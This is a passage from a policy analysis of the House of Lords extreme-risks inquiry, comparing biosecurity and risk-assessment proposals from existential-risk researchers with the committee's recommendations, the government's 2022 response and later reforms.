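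At the biosecurity session two months later, Catherine Rhodes compared the British biodefence strategy with a US one of about the same date (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 3 February 2021). Roughly a third of the US strategy covered implementation, while the British one had a single page on it, which only described the committees in charge. Lord Browne added that the governance board had apparently met twice in two years, and that the ministerial sub-committee above it had disappeared in July 2019 because the government needed the capacity for Brexit. Rhodes wanted a plan detailed enough for outsiders to tell what officials should have delivered and by when.

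Millett thought Britain was better prepared for natural outbreaks than for accidents or attacks, and better prepared for familiar hazards than for the misuse of advanced biotechnology. He thought governments neglected some rare disasters, including a sophisticated biological attack, the least likely event he described. He told the House of Lords committee that the security services had concentrated on knife and vehicle attacks, and that some of the government's usual advisers doubted anyone would ever misuse biology deliberately. The government had been confident of Britain's readiness, telling the World Health Organization in 2019 that the country had 93% of the capacity it needed under the international rules on disease outbreaks.

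COVID-19 had exposed some of the gaps in Britain's preparedness. Cassidy Nelson of FHI said Britain lacked diagnostic tests early in the pandemic and had hesitated to use private laboratories. South Korea expanded testing quickly, having had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. Nelson also found no robust British system for monitoring pathogens in people and animals. Rhodes pointed to late border controls, known shortages of protective equipment and hospitals that were 95–98% full every winter. She supported a suggestion that the health service should be able to expand by at least 20% in an emergency.

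### Oversight of dual-use research

Nelson's most specific criticism was about dual-use research, which has beneficial purposes but could also help someone cause harm. The 2018 strategy had promised ministerial oversight of it, but as far as she knew, no minister had been given the job. Companies that make DNA to order screened their orders only voluntarily, and journal editors had told her group that they did not know how to assess risky papers. She told the House of Lords committee that no country did this well.

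She wanted checks when funders award grants, while laboratories do the work and before journals publish it. Otherwise, debate would start only once the information was public. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, would need to be able to screen proposals. Lord Willetts, who sat on its board, described how FBI agents attended synthetic biology conferences so that scientists would trust them enough to report concerns. Nelson supported a similar liaison officer for Britain. Millett had proposed one in December, along with a leadership council to connect government, universities and business.

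Willetts asked whether the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council could take this on. Rhodes preferred a body with a broader remit, because some risks arise where biology meets other technologies. She also said that export controls built around equipment and materials had to catch up with biology's increasing reliance on data.

Lord Rees doubted that controls could work. He feared that enforcing them worldwide would be as hopeless as enforcing drug and tax laws, and that one or two people could cause a catastrophe. Rhodes agreed that enforcement would be difficult and put some hope in educating scientists, though even that might give ideas to the wrong people. Nelson answered that controls could greatly reduce the number of people capable of an attack, even if they did not stop everyone. This is a good reason to have controls, but it leaves much of Rees's worry unanswered, since he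 assumed that one or two attackers would be enough.

### Britain's role abroad and a single responsible body

Millett told the House of Lords committee that the right international forums already existed but Britain was taking less part in them. The Ministry of Defence had made large cuts to a programme that worked with other countries to reduce biological threats, and the disarmament mission in Geneva had shrunk. The defence and foreign ministries both lost key experts in 2020, and he said the remaining teams were less well resourced than a local McDonald's.

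Nelson saw the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, as a chance for Britain to lead, including on funding. Rhodes told the committee that other countries might be less willing to cooperate with Britain if they lost trust in it over the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines.

Nelson and Millett both wanted one body to take responsibility for preventing and preparing for all biological threats. The agencies the government was creating during the pandemic would be busy responding to it, and Nelson feared that Britain would end up with a very good plan for coronaviruses and little else. Rhodes also favoured a central unit, but she questioned the timing, because new institutions might focus too much on COVID-19 if ministers designed them before learning its lessons.

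The biosecurity chapter of *Future Proof*, to which Nelson and Millett contributed with Gregory Lewis, repeats the case for a single body. Its four priorities for a national centre, beginning with countering biological weapons, closely match those Millett had listed for the committee. Ord and Mercer put the cost at £1 million a year, which seems very little for a body whose duties include national coordination. They accepted that the new UK Health Security Agency could do the job instead.

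The chapter also goes beyond the oral evidence by calling for compulsory screening of DNA orders, unless all companies adopt it voluntarily, and a £3 million prize for software to help doctors use metagenomics, a method that sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens. Ord and Mercer suggest that COVID-19 might have taken a different course if metagenomics had been widely available at the start of 2020. It could have helped doctors recognise a new virus sooner. But earlier identification would not have fixed the problem Nelson had described to the committee, that Britain watched the disease spread in Italy and still did not have enough tests.

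## What the committee and the government accepted

The committee's report ends with 59 conclusions and recommendations, many of which match what the existential-risk researchers had asked for. It is harder to tell how many came from them. The footnotes are a partial guide because they usually name the witness behind an argument, but members could have taken an idea from a submission without citing it, or cited a witness for a view they already held. On several points, a former minister, a statistician and the government's chief scientist had called for the same change.

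When CSER announced the report on its website, it listed places where the committee had cited CSER staff. It noted separately that two of the recommendations, a Chief Risk Officer and a longer time frame for the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), had featured in recent work by CSER, FHI and other British researchers.

### Adopted, with the researchers cited

The committee named Beard, Millett and CSER's written submission among its sources on the value of horizon scanning and scenarios. It recommended that officials make more use of such techniques in assessing risks and developing policy. The House of Lords report repeats Beard's warning about "hype" and conditions for good foresight work. Of these conditions, the recommendation includes only the call for a varied group, and the rest of it concerns training, pay and career paths. Officials could follow it in full without providing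 the transparency that Beard cared about most. The committee had also heard from Peter Ho, an adviser to Singapore's government, which ties scenario planning to its strategy and budget. This working example may have influenced the committee as much as the academic case did.

The committee quoted CSER's argument that global risks call for international agreements as well as national efforts. It also cited Millett's complaint that Britain had become less active in international forums, and Nelson's call for Britain to lead on biological threats. It asked the government to say which forums and agreements it would pursue and to commit long-term funding. The most specific part of the recommendation, a worldwide disease surveillance scheme with agreements to share data, came from Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, agreed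 with Millett that the necessary international bodies already existed.

The committee's conclusions matched the researchers' evidence most closely on the 2018 Biological Security Strategy. Millett had said that carrying out the strategy would do much to close the gaps. The House of Lords committee concluded that the government's failure to carry it out had made it "ineffectual", and asked for a new version with an implementation plan so that people could track its progress. Rhodes had requested almost the same thing. The committee also noted, without crediting her, that the old strategy had said little about implementation. The researchers were not the only source of such criticism, since a joint committee of both Houses had already criticised the lack of leadership on biosecurity.

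The rest of the biosecurity evidence had less effect. The committee quoted Nelson on the lack of oversight of dual-use research, but used the point only to argue for international cooperation. It did not recommend checks on research grants, screening of DNA orders or a single body responsible for biological threats.

### Adopted, but credited to other witnesses

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year window. He said a short period allowed a more nuanced account of a risk, while a longer one brought more uncertainty about how the risk would develop. Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee sided with Vallance and two other critics, Lord Harris of the National Preparedness Commission and the disaster researcher Carina Fearnley. It did not cite Hilton, who had made the same objection in writing.

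The committee recommended assessing risks over five years, with annual updates, and also over 15 years for slow-building, unlikely and especially serious risks. These longer periods would help most with growing dangers, such as antimicrobial resistance, and much less with rare disasters whose likelihood is steady. An event with a one-in-1,000 chance each year has about a 0.2% chance of happening within two years and a 0.5% chance within five. That difference is less than one point on a scale where each point means a tenfold increase, and other steady risks would rise by about the same factor.

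The committee was blunter about the scores themselves. Its report warns that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and that the grid may create false confidence. It cites Millett's point that people fixate on likelihood and forget impact. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, added a criticism that Hilton had not made. He said the overall impact score was not meaningful because it averaged several kinds of harm. A disaster could score five for deaths but lower overall because it did little damage to international relations, for example.

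As a remedy, the committee proposed a second grid that compared impact with vulnerability. Hilton and CSER had both wanted more attention to vulnerability, but the committee cited the engineer Kristen MacAskill and a group led by Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate risk. It also wanted several scenarios for any risk that could unfold in different ways, an idea it credited to Vallance and two of his predecessors. Hilton's two scenarios were instead meant to let ministers compare risks fairly. Several versions of a flood would not do that unless officials wrote scenarios on the same basis for every risk.

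Hall also gave the strongest evidence on linked risks. In tests of the electricity system, 40% of the failures his group examined caused failures in other infrastructure. About 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure at risk of flooding. Ian Lisk, who chaired a group of public bodies that reviewed natural hazards for the government, warned that no country had solved the problem of linked risks. The NSRA partly addressed it, since officials already drew up planning assumptions from the consequences that many risks shared. The committee wanted to organise the whole assessment around such consequences and add scenarios in which one failure leads to another. This resembles CSER's systems approach, but the committee was thinking mainly of infrastructure and did not take up CSER's idea of analysing how a threat becomes a global catastrophe.

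Officials shared some of their critics' concerns about secrecy. Hargreaves praised the process for being free of political interference, and said the government could not let in everyone with a passing interest, but he called independent challenge "probably our highest priority for the next round". Nine expert groups reviewed parts of the assessment, and outsiders could not easily find out who sat on them. Some agencies in Lisk's group lacked the security clearance to review the whole process.

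The committee read the restricted version of the assessment and decided that much of it did not need to be secret. It told the government to publish it except where doing so would directly endanger national security. Hilton had asked for published estimates, but for this the committee relied on witnesses such as Ricketts and Charlotte Pickles, the director of the think tank Reform. It also wanted the Secretariat to keep producing the assessment, so officials would still control the document that outsiders were challenging.

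### The Chief Risk Officer

The committee's largest proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any ministry, under a new Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit departments, publish its own analysis and have a permanent council of expert advisers. Ministers would sign off annual reports for Parliament to debate.

Here the House of Lords report draws on evidence from Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, and the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, among others. Letwin wanted an independent body with statutory powers. He argued that a resilience minister would never have the rank to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister spend money on something that was not happening. Spiegelhalter wanted a prominent person or body to scrutinise preparations. Hargreaves described the Secretariat's existing approach as support rather than audit, "carrot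 rather than stick", and accepted that its light-touch approach to departments needed to improve.

None of the witnesses the committee quoted in making this case used the title "Chief Risk Officer". Hilton and *Future Proof* both did, which makes this the best candidate for uncredited influence. But the title is common in business, and the committee had also heard from insurers and associations of risk managers.

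Hilton and CLTR wanted the officer to oversee departments and a separate institution to audit the system, but the committee gave both jobs to one office, which would check departments against standards it had written. This is simpler and probably cheaper, but only Parliament and the National Audit Office would be well placed to notice if the standards were wrong.

The committee also agreed with *Future Proof* that the Treasury's discount rates put too little weight on future benefits. Letwin had told the committee that the method did not suit rare, very damaging events. It recommended a spending target for resilience, based on what the new office said the country needed.

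### What the committee left out

The committee defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would damage many parts of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. "Loss of value", one of the harms in the definition, echoes CSER's wording. But the definition also covered regional risks and had no separate category for human extinction. The link to government objectives fits the evidence of Suzanne Raine, a Cambridge lecturer in geopolitics, who argued that officials cannot fully assess risks until ministers have said what they are trying to achieve. This link makes sense for national planning but fits CSER's concerns poorly, because the harm of a global catastrophe would mostly fall on people outside Britain or not yet born.

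The committee did not recommend Hilton's proposal to extend the impact scale beyond five, or any change to the cut-off for events rarer than one in 100,000 years. It did ask for a short list of "very high-consequence risks", which might have included some of those rarer events. It made no recommendation on future generations or on who should pay for global risks. CSER quoted Sean O hEigeartaigh, then its executive director, as welcoming "specific offices tasked with leading on global risk mitigation". This overstated the proposal's scope, since the office the committee proposed would have audited Britain's own preparedness.

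### The government's reply

The UK Government replied on 17 March 2022. Its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* accepted many of the recommendations, promised to consider others and rejected two. It said the government had already identified many of the improvements through internal reviews and other reports, including one by the National Audit Office. The dates partly support this. Ministers had promised in March 2021, nine months before the committee reported, to review the NSRA's method, and the new Biological Security Strategy was part of the same programme.

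The government accepted the recommendation on foresight and cited new training for senior civil servants. It also announced a project on how long-term trends, such as an ageing population and digital technology, might interact with the risks in the NSRA. It accepted the recommendation on international action, but left the details of forums and agreements to a forthcoming resilience strategy. It also backed a disease surveillance network that the World Health Organization was developing.

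For the NSRA, the UK Government said it had considered the committee's advice alongside a "semi-independent" review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. Several hundred people had contributed, including academics and local planners. The government still saw using one method for every kind of risk as a strength.

The government agreed in principle that departments needed more accountability, but put off a decision on the office and the Chief Risk Officer until after a review of crisis management and the public inquiry into COVID-19. It worried mainly that a new body might make the people who managed the risks less accountable. That objection is reasonable against an office that takes over departments' work, but less convincing against one that audits them, because the Secretariat had no power to audit them and ministers faced little pressure over bad plans. The government instead offered a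 head of the risk management profession and trials of common standards for emergency preparedness. These could improve practice, but neither would give Parliament an independent judgement.

### After 2022

The government published the promised strategy, the UK Government Resilience Framework, in December 2022. It created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and committed the government to an annual statement to Parliament on risk. The Head of Resilience has some of the duties the committee had in mind, but is a civil servant in the department that runs the system. In July 2024 the COVID-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, which is close to what Letwin had asked for.

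The researchers got more of what they wanted on the assessment itself. By the 2023 National Risk Register, officials were assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years, though they kept the two-year window for deliberate attacks. They also moved chronic risks, which build slowly, into a separate process and published an analysis of them in July 2025. The highest level on the impact scale was still five.

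| Issue | Researchers' proposal | Committee, December 2021 | Government, March 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | Global catastrophes and extinction | Wide damage to society and government objectives | No recommendation to answer | No extinction category in the 2023 or 2025 register |
| Two-year window | Look further ahead; include rarer events | Five years, plus 15 for some risks | Considered in its review of the method | Five years, but two for deliberate attacks |
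| Scores | Extend the impact scale; show damage with and without precautions | Warned of false confidence; several scenarios per risk | Considered in its review of the method | Scores still run from one to five |
| Vulnerability and linked risks | Study weak systems and how harm spreads | Impact–vulnerability grid; cascading scenarios | Considered in its review; project on long-term trends | Chronic risks analysis, 2025 |
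| Secrecy and challenge | Publish estimates; get a second opinion | Publish unless there is a direct security risk | Outside review; forum with experts | Fuller public register from 2023 |
| Oversight | Chief Risk Officer and a separate auditor | One independent office under a Chief Risk Officer | Agreed in principle; decision postponed | Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office |
| Foresight | Regular, open exercises across risk areas | More use of foresight; better training | Accepted | Government AI scenarios, 2025 |
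| International action | Fill gaps in agreements; lead on arms control | Clear aims, long-term funding, disease surveillance | Accepted | WHO launched its surveillance network in 2023 |
| Biological Security Strategy | A detailed plan and one responsible body | New strategy with an implementation plan | Accepted | New strategy, June 2023 |

The Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023, more than a year after it came out. The House has since appointed a National Resilience Committee, which must report by 30 November 2026.

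### Artificial intelligence

The committee made much less use of the evidence it received on AI. Its report has sections on climate change, solar storms, biological threats, COVID-19, an Icelandic volcano and a Derbyshire reservoir, but none on AI. None of its 59 conclusions and recommendations mentions AI.

The committee summarised the four technology witnesses' evidence on AI risk in a single sentence, writing that they all stressed the value of international efforts. A footnote attributes this to Millett, who was not at the session. The sentence also leaves out the witnesses' disagreement over how much Britain could do alone.

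A few of the committee's general recommendations would have helped with AI. The committee wanted more frequent assessments of risks that change quickly, an idea it took from a digital identity programme at the Alan Turing Institute. It also wanted planners to concentrate on outcomes, as Cave had advised, though it credited that argument to others. It did not adopt CSER's proposals on military AI or on outside checks of AI developers. This may be because the biosecurity witnesses could show the committee a government strategy that ministers had failed to carry out, while the AI witnesses mostly described broad changes in society.

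The government later went further than the committee had asked. In its 2023 register, it included AI among the chronic risks, mentioning harmful disinformation and the danger of losing economic competitiveness. It did not give AI a worst-case scenario or a score of its own.
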